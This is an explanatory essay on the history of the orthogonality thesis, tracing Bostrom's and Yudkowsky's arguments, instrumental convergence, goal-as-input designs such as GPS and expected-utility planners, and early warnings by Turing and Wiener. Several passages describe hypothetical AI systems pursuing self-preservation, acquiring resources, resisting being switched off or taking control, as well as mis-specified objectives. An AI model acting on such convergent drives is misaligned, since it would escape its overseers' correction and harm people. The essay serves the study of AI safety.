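# The history of the orthogonality idea: what AI researchers agreed and disputed about goal-directed machines

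## What the orthogonality idea says and what it leaves open

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that, among possible minds, capability does not determine goals. A highly intelligent machine might have the goal of curing diseases or of counting grains of sand, and an observer could not tell which from its intelligence alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, named the thesis in 2012. It has since become both a standard premise and a standard target of criticism in debates about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would be safe. Much of the disagreement depends on which claim a writer means, because the name covers both modest and bold ones.

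### Agents, goals and intelligence

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on their predicted results. A route planner that compares the likely travel times of several roads and picks the quickest is a simple agent. A thermometer is not an agent, because it doesn't choose anything. An agent doesn't need a body or feelings.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. If a man saves money to visit his sister, the money is an instrumental goal and her company may be a final one. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Bostrom (2012) observes in *The Superintelligent Will* that people often seem to value their own survival for its own sake. A machine, by contrast, might care about staying switched on only because its work would otherwise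 go unfinished.

Theorists often write an agent's final goals down as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an agent can seldom be sure what an action will lead to, it weights the numbers by probability. For an action *a*, it multiplies the chance of each possible outcome *o* by the utility of that outcome and adds up the results:

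expected utility of *a* = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

It then takes the action with the highest total. P contains the agent's beliefs about how the world works, and U contains everything it cares about. By acting this way, the agent steers the future towards outcomes it ranks highly. This is an idealisation that fits people badly. In an interview with the writer Martin Ford in *Architects of Intelligence*, Bostrom calls humans "a mess", with different parts of the mind pulling in different directions and no single goal from which the rest follow.

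The thesis uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense. Bostrom takes it to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which excludes any further faculty that a mind might need to judge whether its ends are worth having. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom explained in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that the computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was clever only at chess. The scientific community does not qualify either, because although it has achieved much more than any one person, it is too loosely joined to count as a single intellect.

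### "Orthogonal" and "more or less"

Bostrom first states the thesis in these words: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He then says more plainly that a mind of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal".

Two lines are orthogonal when they meet at a right angle. On a map, a town's longitude can't be worked out from its latitude, and any combination of the two is a possible location. Bostrom describes a similar graph, with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a logically possible agent. The image is loose because goals, unlike latitudes, have no numerical order.

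The hedge "more or less" allows for some combinations of intelligence and goal that may be impossible. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal. An intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, might not stay intelligent for long. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) therefore treat the thesis as a guide to what is typically possible rather than an infallible principle.

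Later writers sometimes drop the hedge. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) equates the thesis with "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values, which is a stronger claim than Bostrom's sentence makes. His own alternative wording, quoted in *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), can mislead in another way. He calls intelligence and final goals "independent variables", though again with caveats. A statistician might take this to mean that the clever AI systems among those people actually build will be no more likely to have one goal than another. The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals could exist, not how often each will occur.

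### The paperclip maximiser

The usual example of the orthogonality idea is a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-editors, defines it as an agent that always takes the action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. In a more detailed version, its utility is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the time each one lasts. Suppose the machine can either make 1,000 clips that will last ten years, or gamble on a coin toss that yields 3,000 such clips or none. The safe option is worth 10,000 clip-years and the gamble is worth 15,000 on average, so the machine gambles, because it considers only clip-years. If an engineer replaced this utility function with one that counted healthy children, the machine could still use the same knowledge of the world and the same arithmetic.

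In 2003 Bostrom called a superintelligence with an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, "perfectly possible", but he did not predict that anyone would build one. According to the Alignment Forum wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, paperclips suited the example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips, unlike curing cancer or winning a war, stir no feelings. Bostrom told Ford that the story was a "cartoon example" in which almost any other goal could replace paperclips.

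The paperclip story has two versions. In the one Bostrom told Ford, a factory owner puts an AI in charge of making paperclips and it makes far more than he wanted, so the fault lies in the instruction he gave. Yudkowsky has said that he intended a different story, in which people try to give the AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary from outside. The entry's new title therefore refers to tiny molecular squiggles, which nobody asked for, instead of paperclips. Either version can illustrate orthogonality, since the thesis concerns which goals a capable mind could have, regardless of how it acquired them.

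### Why different goals can lead to similar behaviour

A paperclip maximiser and a machine that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would have no final goal in common, yet both could use more energy, more raw material and a guarantee against being switched off. The idea that agents with very different final goals share instrumental goals is called instrumental convergence. Bostrom discusses self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Miller and colleagues compare this to how we can guess that a stranger would like to be healthy and have money, even if we know nothing about what the stranger cares about.

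Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, from an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals people intend), gives a more exact definition. X is a convergent instrumental strategy if, for most goals that one can state compactly, the best strategy open to an agent has feature X. The definition says "most" because a machine whose final goal was to be switched off would have no lasting use for survival.

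*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) states explicitly that orthogonality does not conflict with convergence among instrumental goals, because orthogonality is a claim about final goals. The worry about paperclips depends on both ideas. In an interview published by Oxford University Press (2014), Bostrom said that most final goals an artificial agent might have are not evil in themselves, and that the danger comes from the sub-goals they entail.

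### The weak form, the strong form and implementation dependence

The weak form of the thesis is that, for any achievable goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist. "Achievable" excludes goals that nobody could work towards even if they wanted to. Yudkowsky's example, in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, is making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. He also excludes goals that dictate how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. To refute the weak form, someone would have to identify an ordinary, achievable goal that no highly intelligent mind could have. It would not be enough to show that minds with a particular goal are rare, or that nobody would want to build one.

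The strong form is the further claim that such an agent need be no more complicated, inefficient or unstable than its goal requires. Yudkowsky illustrates this by imagining that aliens offer people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no particular trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would still remember to grow food. If the strong form is true, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as people, or even a superintelligence, working for the money.

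The strong form would be false if having a certain goal made an agent worse at pursuing it. Perhaps a mind could go on wanting paperclips only if something prevented it from noticing how pointless they are, and perhaps that blind spot would make it a worse planner than the hired superintelligence. The strong form would also be false if some goals were unusually hard to keep. An agent has reflective stability if it chooses to keep its present goals when it is able to rewrite itself. If only minds with kindly goals, or only minds with selfish ones, could be reflectively stable, then a paperclip maximiser would face a difficulty unrelated to making paperclips.

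In the discussion beneath the Arbital page, Yudkowsky proposes that the thesis holds if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as efficient in its thinking as any other agent with equal resources. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had assumed a stricter test, in which the gap must shrink towards zero as systems become more sophisticated. A permanent penalty of 3% would therefore refute the strong form on Christiano's reading but not on Yudkowsky's.

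The labels cause confusion because Miller and colleagues use "weak" and "strong" for a different distinction, which concerns an agent's environment. Their strong thesis is that more or less any combination of intelligence and final goal can persist in any environment, including one full of powerful rivals. Their weak thesis is only that each such combination can persist in at least one environment. A counterexample to their strong thesis is therefore not necessarily a counterexample to Yudkowsky's strong form.

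Both of Yudkowsky's forms concern what could exist, whereas implementation dependence is the claim that the methods people can actually use to build AI could yield either well-meaning or harmful systems, depending on what the builders do. It would be false if every workable method led to well-meaning systems, or if every one led to harmful systems. Yudkowsky calls the opposing view "pragmatic inevitability", the idea that almost any feasible method would produce the same goal, whatever the builders intended.

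The strong form entails the weak form, but neither entails implementation dependence, because a mind may be possible even if people have no method for building it. Bostrom notes in a footnote that his thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing, even if they knew how to build the intelligence. Implementation dependence also does not require the full range of goals to be possible. It could be true even if paperclip maximisers were impossible, so long as people could build both kind machines and cruel ones.

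### The rival view

The main rival to the orthogonality idea is moral convergence, the view that sufficiently intelligent minds come to hold good goals, or at least the same goals. On this view, a machine built to make paperclips would eventually reflect on its purpose, find it silly and take up something better, such as the welfare of all thinking creatures. Yudkowsky mentions a related but bleaker view that doesn't involve morality, in which any AI would end up pursuing only its own survival.

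Stronger and weaker versions of moral convergence contradict different claims. If no highly intelligent mind could keep a bad goal, the weak form is false, and so is the strong form. A more cautious believer might say that bad goals only make a mind somewhat less intelligent, which contradicts the strong form alone. Someone else might accept that brilliant and wicked machines could exist, but expect the machines people build to turn out well whichever sensible method they use. This person can accept both forms but rejects implementation dependence.

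Moral internalism is a related family of philosophical views that connect judging something right with being motivated to do it. Most of these views are compatible with orthogonality. For example, an internalist may hold that a person who calls an act right is thereby reporting some motive to do it, which doesn't settle whether a machine would ever make such a judgement. The version that Arbital calls "universalist" conflicts with orthogonality because it holds that what is right must motivate any being that understands it.

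### What the thesis does not assert

Orthogonality is a claim about which machines could exist, not about which goals deserve approval. This makes it different from moral relativism, the doctrine that no morality is better justified than any other. Someone can believe that cruelty is wrong as a matter of fact and also that a clever machine could be cruel.

The orthogonality thesis requires that some suitable design exist for each goal, but it doesn't imply that every design will accept every goal. AIXI-tl, a theoretical design for a general-purpose agent, can pursue only goals defined over its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Yudkowsky notes that it would be hard to adapt it to pursue a goal concerning the number of diamonds in its surroundings.

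The orthogonality idea also leaves room for predicting what an AI will do. Bostrom lists three grounds for prediction: what the AI's designers intended, if they were competent; the motives it might inherit if it was copied from a human brain; and the instrumental goals that most agents share.

Finally, the thesis does not imply that harmful AI is likely. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, is as pessimistic as any organisation in the field, and it lists orthogonality as only one of three sources of danger, alongside instrumental convergence and the technical difficulty of giving a very capable system the right goal. Someone who accepted orthogonality but thought it easy to give such a system the right goal would have good reason to be optimistic. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) limits the thesis to the claim that training a very capable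 system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, including human welfare.

### Hope and worry

The orthogonality thesis implies that a superintelligence that cares about people is possible in principle, because intelligence does not dictate bad goals any more than good ones. Bostrom made this point in the same paragraph as his paperclip example, where he found "nothing implausible" in a superintelligence whose highest goal was to serve humanity and which had no wish to rebel. Whether anyone can build one is a practical question, and the hope of doing so rests on implementation dependence.

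The worry is that a machine given the wrong goal would not correct the mistake itself. Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence must have the curiosity, benevolence and humility that often accompany wisdom in humans. He thinks it is no less possible, and probably easier, to build one that values only the digits of pi. Such a machine might fully understand that its makers had wanted something else, but it would have no reason to change what it does unless it already cared about what they wanted, either as an end in itself or as a means to more digits.

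## How AI research came to treat the goal as a separate input

Programmers began to separate a machine's goal from its problem-solving methods more than fifty years before Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. They did so because a program that accepts a new goal as data is more useful than one that needs rewriting for every problem. This practical reason didn't depend on a theory about all possible minds. The practice later spread from programs to textbooks and formal definitions of intelligence.

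### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the first version of the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957, hoping that one method would solve many kinds of problem. *Report on a general problem-solving program* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959) outlined the design. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) described a later version in enough detail to show where the program stores its goal.

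In GPS a goal is a piece of data. Newell defines it as "a collection of information that defines a desired state of affairs", together with the means of reaching that state and a record of earlier attempts. The program has three types of goal: to transform one expression into another, to reduce a difference between two expressions, and to apply an operator, which is a permitted move such as a rule of logic.

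GPS pursues a goal by means-ends analysis. It compares the current expression with what the goal describes, picks out a difference, and looks in a table for operators that reduce that kind of difference. If a promising operator doesn't yet fit the expression, GPS sets a further goal of making it fit.

Newell follows GPS through a small logic problem, turning "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The program first detects that R is on the wrong side, so it applies a rule that swaps the two halves of an "and" statement and gets "(not-P implies Q) and R". It compares again and finds "implies" where the target has "or", so it applies a rule that replaces one with the other and gets "(P or Q) and R". Swapping P and Q then produces the target. The program works through ten goals in all. Its user supplied only the first, and GPS generated the other nine because they helped achieve it,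 so they were instrumental goals.

The core of the program took up about 4,700 words of computer memory and contained no information about logic or any other subject. Newell put that information in separate "task environments". Another part, the Experimenter, gave the core "the problems we wish it to attempt". To prove a different theorem, a user typed in a different goal and left the methods unchanged.

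This version of GPS had only two complete task environments, one for logic and one for the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river. For each, a programmer had to write down the objects, the operators and the differences that mattered. The river puzzle needed about 900 words of new routines and data. So it was easy to change the goal within a subject, but GPS couldn't work on a goal from a new subject until somebody had supplied the necessary knowledge. GPS showed that one set of methods could serve many goals, though all of those goals were small and alike.

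In their Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon (1976) also treated the goal as a separate input. A system receives a problem, which includes a test that any solution must pass, and generates candidates until one passes. Since it can't try everything, its intelligence consists in "making wise choices of what to do next", so that it finds real solutions early. On this account, questioning the test doesn't make a system more intelligent.

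### Simon on what reason can do

Simon defended the separation of goals from reasoning most fully in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), a book that grew out of lectures at Stanford University in 1982. He calls reason "wholly instrumental". It cannot choose a destination, he writes, and "at best it can tell us how to get there". He compares it to a hired gun who will work for good goals or bad ones.

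Herbert Simon's argument starts from the premise that there are no conclusions without premises. Reasoning derives statements from other statements, and no accepted rule of inference derives a statement about what somebody ought to do from purely factual ones. A person deciding how to act therefore needs values as well as facts before reasoning can begin. *Simon and Knight* (Spender, 2024) quotes him as saying that reason gets to work "only after it has been supplied with a suitable set of inputs". Justifying those inputs by logic would take further values and facts, which would need justifying in turn.

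Simon's distinction between "is" and "ought" goes back to the philosopher David Hume, and Simon refers readers to a twentieth-century restatement by A. J. Ayer. According to Spender, Simon grasped the importance of the distinction as an undergraduate in the 1930s, while writing a paper on how the city of Milwaukee divided scarce money between competing aims. He also called himself a logical positivist, a follower of the school that denied scientific meaning to statements about values. He held this philosophical view about twenty years before he helped write GPS, so his programs and his philosophy are not independent evidence about goals.

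Simon's main example is Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, which he uses to argue that reason "was not, could not have been, our principal shield against Nazism." He recommends reading the book as though preparing for a debate, and finds its reasoning no worse than that of most persuasive writing. If a reader accepted Hitler's false claims about who had caused Europe's economic troubles, much of the Nazi programme would follow from an ordinary concern for German welfare. Simon blames the alleged facts and the "outrageous values", above all the sharp line between a "we" who matter and a "they" to whom anything may be done.

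The Hitler example shows that reasoning of ordinary quality can serve terrible ends. It shows less about exceptional reasoning, because a much more intelligent Hitler might have noticed that his facts were false, and part of his programme would then have lost its support. The line he drew between "we" and "they" would remain. Simon thinks that when people draw this line in different places, better facts and reasoning cannot resolve their conflict "in any obvious way". This claim is more cautious than "wholly instrumental" suggests.

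Simon also leaves much room for arguing about values. He points out that most statements about what people ought to do concern means to something else. "Live within your income", for example, is a means to other goals, so a student may do well to break the rule and borrow to finish a degree. People can use reason to criticise a value that interferes with their other values, or one they hold only because it serves a deeper one. In the terms of the orthogonality debate, Simon's limit on reason applies only to final goals, not instrumental ones.

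### Newell's principle of rationality

Newell turned the working habit into a theory in 1980, in the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Engineers already described computers at several levels, from electrical circuits up to the symbols in a program. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) proposed one more, at which an observer describes a system only by its knowledge, its goals and the actions it can take. Most people need no theory of a friend's brain to expect her at a restaurant if she has promised to come and knows where it is.

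Newell's principle of rationality is the one law that governs behaviour at the knowledge level. Under this principle, an agent with "knowledge that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals" will "select that action". Newell treats a goal as knowledge too, since it describes a state of affairs, but he keeps it separate from the agent's other knowledge because it plays a different part in the choice of action. The principle works the same way whatever the goal describes.

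Newell expected his listeners to feel that they had thought this way all along. He said he was drawing out an idea already present in AI practice, and that the rest of the world used the word "knowledge" differently. This is good evidence that the separation was familiar to the field by 1980, although it comes from one eminent member. In the same address, Newell reported that a recent questionnaire on how programs should represent knowledge had drawn some eighty replies and revealed no consensus on anything important. Researchers could evidently share a way of talking about goals and knowledge while disagreeing about almost every aspect of representing knowledge in a program.

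Newell put limits on his principle that later summaries tend to omit. He called the knowledge level an approximation and said that it was "radically incomplete", because whole ranges of behaviour cannot be predicted from knowledge and goals alone. He illustrated this with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a beautiful rival, and her lover will open whichever door she indicates. She wants him to live but doesn't want the rival to have him. Even with a complete list of her knowledge and goals, a reader can't work out which door she chose.

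Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the agent's behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. The observer ascribes the agent's goals as well. Newell still thought he had found a real level of organisation, not just a convenient point of view, but he presented this as a scientific hypothesis that might turn out to be "dead wrong".

### Expected utility and the "standard model"

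A utility function specifies how much an agent prefers one outcome to another. Economists and statisticians had developed this approach by the middle of the twentieth century, and it entered AI teaching through Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which became the field's standard textbook. In their account, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, using probabilities based on its evidence so far. New evidence changes the probabilities but not the utilities.

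The mathematics behind the rule restricts the form of an agent's preferences but puts almost no limits on their content. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a utility function can represent an agent's preferences between gambles if those preferences meet a few consistency conditions. For example, an agent that prefers apples to pears and pears to plums must also prefer apples to plums. An agent can meet all the conditions even if it prefers famine to plenty.

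Newell and Simon both had doubts about utility theory. Newell objected that a complete utility function specifies every choice in advance, so using one means giving up the attempt to explain choices by connecting a few goals with knowledge of the world. Simon admired the theory but thought no human could follow it, since it requires a consistent ranking of every possible future, a full list of options and a probability for everything that might happen. He observed that people on a diet keep tempting food out of sight, which would be pointless if a single consistent utility function guided them. He had used the theory to help factories plan production, by treating utility as the negative of cost, but he regarded that as a very small part of a manager's world. He also noted that the theory does not explain where values come from.

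Russell and Norvig distinguish a performance measure, which is the designer's standard for judging an agent, from a utility function, which is part of the agent itself. If a designer judges a robot vacuum cleaner by how much dirt it picks up, the best strategy may be to collect the dirt, dump it on the floor and collect it again. Only some of the agent designs in their standard textbook have a separate goal. Simpler reflex agents follow rules such as "if the square is dirty, clean it", and a programmer who wanted one to do something else would have to rewrite its rules.

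In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell calls the general approach the "standard model", in which people build machines that optimise and supply the objective from outside. He finds the same pattern in control theory, where engineers minimise a cost function, in statistics, where the aim is to minimise a loss function, and in economics. He criticises the model because people cannot write down everything they care about, so a capable machine with a fixed objective may do great harm while pursuing it. He would rather build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence of it. He objects to fixing the objective in advance, but he does not expect intelligence to supply the right one.

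### One planner with different goals

A small example shows how the separation works. A program controls a reservoir above a town and must choose how full to keep it this week. It predicts a 20% chance of a storm. A full reservoir generates the most electricity but leaves no room for floodwater.

| Plan | No storm (80%) | Storm (20%) | Average electricity | Average houses flooded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
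| Keep it full | 100 MWh, no houses flooded | 100 MWh, 50 houses flooded | 100 MWh | 10 |
| Keep it half full | 70 MWh, no houses flooded | 90 MWh, 10 houses flooded | 74 MWh | 2 |
| Keep it nearly empty | 10 MWh, no houses flooded | 40 MWh, no houses flooded | 16 MWh | 0 |

If the utility function counts only electricity, the planner keeps the reservoir full, because that gives the highest average, 100. If the function instead subtracts a point for every flooded house and ignores electricity, the planner keeps the reservoir nearly empty. The numbers in the table are the same in both cases, so the planner predicts floods equally accurately, but in the first case those predictions don't affect what it does.

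A third utility function might give one point for each megawatt-hour and take away five for each flooded house. The full reservoir scores 100 − 50 = 50, the half-full one 74 − 10 = 64, and the nearly empty one 16, so the planner keeps the reservoir half full. If a better forecast lowers the estimated chance of a storm to 2%, the scores become 95, 69.4 and 10.6, and this planner switches to the full reservoir. The other two planners do not change their plans. Better knowledge can change what a planner does, sometimes drastically, without changing its utility function.

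### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

If intelligence can serve many goals, a measure of it ought to test an agent on many goals. In 2007, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter looked for such a measure. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, they gathered some seventy definitions from reference works, psychologists and AI researchers. They found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with its environment, it concerns success at some goal, and it involves adapting to different goals and environments. They combined these features by defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

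Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions shows how widely people connect intelligence with success at goals, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar minds. Psychologists wrote about half of the definitions, and they were thinking of humans, whose basic goals are much alike. They had little reason to ask whether an equally able creature could want something very different. Legg and Hutter also chose which features to treat as essential, and a definition records how people use a word.

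In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned their sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent, represented as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game, that sends the agent observations and numerical rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

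An environment whose shortest program is 3 bits long has a weight of 1/8, and one that needs 5 bits has a weight of 1/32. An agent with an expected reward of 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second earns weighted rewards of 0.1 and 0.0125. Legg and Hutter define the agent's universal intelligence, Υ, as the sum of these weighted rewards over infinitely many environments. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments, and a strange enough language can reverse the ranking of two agents.

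For orthogonality, it matters more that the reward comes from the environment. Legg and Hutter vary the goal by moving the agent from one environment to another, and they assume that it will try to collect the reward in each. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, gets the highest possible score because it is designed to maximise reward. An agent that predicts perfectly and plans brilliantly but tries to get as little reward as possible would score close to zero. So would a brilliant agent that cared only about paperclips, except where collecting them happened to earn reward. The measure therefore combines an agent's skill with its willingness to pursue the goals that the examiner sets. It captures the idea that intelligence is useful for many purposes, but it does not compare equally intelligent agents with different final goals of their own, which is what the orthogonality thesis is about.

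### Steering, measured in bits

In a series of blog posts in 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky described intelligence as the power to steer the future into outcomes that the agent prefers, so the ranking of outcomes belongs to the agent. He began with a puzzle about chess. An amateur watching Garry Kasparov play a weaker opponent can't predict Kasparov's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as Kasparov. But the amateur can confidently predict that Kasparov will win. An observer who knows a strong player's goal can therefore predict how the game will end much better than the moves that lead there.

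*Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) turns this into a number. The observer lists the possible outcomes, ranks them by the agent's preferences, and counts how many are at least as good as the one that came about:

bits of steering = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

If an agent achieves the single best of 1,024 possible outcomes, it has steered by 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. An outcome that only just makes the top half counts as 1 bit, and each further halving of the target adds another. If some outcomes are more likely than others without steering, the observer can weight them by likelihood instead of counting them equally.

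Each of the reservoir planners picks the best of its three plans by its own ranking, so each scores log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, on Yudkowsky's measure if the plans are treated as the possible outcomes. But the electricity planner scores zero by the ranking of the planner that cares only about floods, because it has picked the worst plan on that ranking. Similarly, a grandmaster who is trying to lose to a child looks like a bad player to someone who assumes he wants to win, but someone who knows his aim can see how skilfully he is losing. The paperclip enthusiast can get credit for pursuing its own goal well under Yudkowsky's measure, but not under the Legg-Hutter measure.

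A drawback of this measure is that an observer has to know the agent's preferences before using it. If the only evidence for those preferences is the outcome, a stone at the bottom of a hill could count as very good at getting there. The observer therefore needs other evidence of what the agent wants, such as its behaviour on different occasions. The measure also doesn't capture how much better one outcome is than another, because it uses only their order. Critics have raised the more basic objection that some capable systems may not be usefully described as agents at all.

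In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky judged intelligence by how much steering an agent achieves for the resources it uses, and over how wide a range of problems. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can learn to build what the other does, whereas a human can study both and build either. The Legg-Hutter definition also takes breadth into account, and neither account treats an agent as more intelligent for having better final goals.

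### How much support the convention gives

These researchers agree only on a method, which is to take a goal as given and then ask how well the system's actions serve it. One can follow that method without believing that every goal is possible for a highly intelligent mind. Newell thought that a complete utility function explained too little, Simon thought that nobody could use one, and Russell thought that nobody should fix one in a powerful machine. Legg and Hutter let the environment set the goal, while Yudkowsky took the agent's own preferences as the goal.

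The programs give the weak form of the thesis some direct support. GPS and the reservoir planner show that a single procedure can pursue opposite goals, and nothing in the expected-utility formula makes this harder as the predictions improve. An agent with unlimited computing power could in principle run the formula with any utility function it could evaluate. This does not show that the same is true of an agent somebody could build, which has to limit how much it computes.

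When a machine has to economise, its knowledge depends more on its goals than the formula implies. Newell observed that there is no end to the facts one could state about a chess position, so a player has to generate only those that bear on the task. Similarly, a reservoir planner whose goal was only to generate electricity would have no reason to find out how many houses stood downstream. If an engineer then swapped in the utility function about floods, the planner would have the new goal at once but would lack the knowledge to pursue it well. It could learn, and an equally capable planner with that goal is still possible. But the goals in the worked example can be swapped so cleanly only because somebody has already filled in the whole table.

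The formula also has no step in which an agent reconsiders its utility function. Programmers left that step out because they wanted machines that did the job they were given, so its absence is not evidence that a mind could not or would not reconsider its goals. A believer in moral convergence can therefore accept that the formula describes many useful programs and still expect a sufficiently intelligent mind to do so. In reply, a defender of orthogonality needs an argument about minds as well as an example of a program.

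## Early disputes over whether a machine could have purposes of its own, 1950 to 1995

While Newell and Simon were writing programs that took a goal as data, other scientists were arguing about whether a machine would keep the goal it was given. Some thought that a clever enough machine would escape human control. Others replied that a machine has no will and can want only what its programmer wants. Both sides seldom defined "will" or "purpose", and they sometimes attacked claims that their opponents had not quite made.

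### Turing on machines taking control

The mathematician Alan Turing raised the subject before artificial intelligence had a name. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, he discussed whether people could reasonably describe computers as brains. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes his warning that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do. Turing expected that people would feel "greatly humbled" as a species even if they could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments".

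Turing went further in another talk at about the same time. He thought that once machines began to think, they would soon surpass human thinking, because they would not die and could improve one another's thinking. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, a possibility raised in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose inhabitants destroy their machines for fear of being overtaken.

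Turing went directly from the idea that machines would surpass human ability to the idea that they would take control. He did not say what the machines would want, or why they would want control. His remarks are good evidence that a founder of computer science took the danger seriously, but they don't show whether he thought a machine's intelligence would determine its goals.

### Wiener's war game and bottle factory

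Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He thought this belief gave people false comfort because they inferred that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

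His main counterexample was a checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. A simple game-playing program gives fixed weights to features such as captured pieces and freedom of movement, then picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also periodically reviews its past games and works out which weights would best have separated wins from losses.

Suppose a program scores a position by adding 5 points for each piece it has more than its opponent and 1 point for each available move it has more than its opponent. Capturing would put it one piece ahead but three moves behind, which scores 5 − 3 = 2. A quieter move would capture nothing and put it one move ahead, which scores 1, so the program captures. If its past games then lead it to count each move as 2 points instead of 1, the capture scores 5 − 6 = −1 and the quiet move scores 2. The program now plays the quiet move,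 although no programmer told it to.

Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could beat the people who had written them. He concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. The programs still had weaknesses, such as using the same strategy at every stage of the game, which made them clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent.

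Wiener worried about machines that combined originality with speed, because such a machine could finish acting before its owner understood what it was doing. He imagined that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with a vast stock of unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in fairy tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son.

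Wiener's more frightening example was a machine trained for nuclear war. Engineers could not train it on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. They would have to use a war game with rules for deciding who had won. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while the country was destroyed. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) connects Wiener's article with the arrival of long-range missiles. A president could recall bombers for two or three hours after ordering an attack, but had only minutes to decide about missiles and could not call them back.

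In both examples, somebody states a purpose badly and then cannot intervene in time. The machine can do harm without any wish of its own. Wiener advised people who could not interrupt a machine to be sure they had given it the purpose they really desired, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener also argued that intelligence itself conflicts with obedience. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He supposed that many clever Greek philosophers must have dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them. If Wiener meant that no highly intelligent mind could have obedience as its final goal, he was rejecting the weak form of the orthogonality thesis for that goal. His example can't support a claim that strong, because the Greek had wants of his own before he was enslaved, and his intelligence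 helped him satisfy them. A machine might have no such wants. The example better supports the more modest claim that a servant who understands the business better than his master will end up making most of the decisions, even if he is trying to obey.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960, restating the belief that Wiener had attacked. Except when a machine malfunctions, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer has specified.

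Subsidiary intentions are instrumental goals, like those that GPS generated for itself. Samuel's account therefore allows for more trouble than he suggested, because a program could reason correctly from its programmer's instructions to an intention that might horrify the programmer. Keeping the bottle factory running at night, against the owner's interests, would be such an intention.

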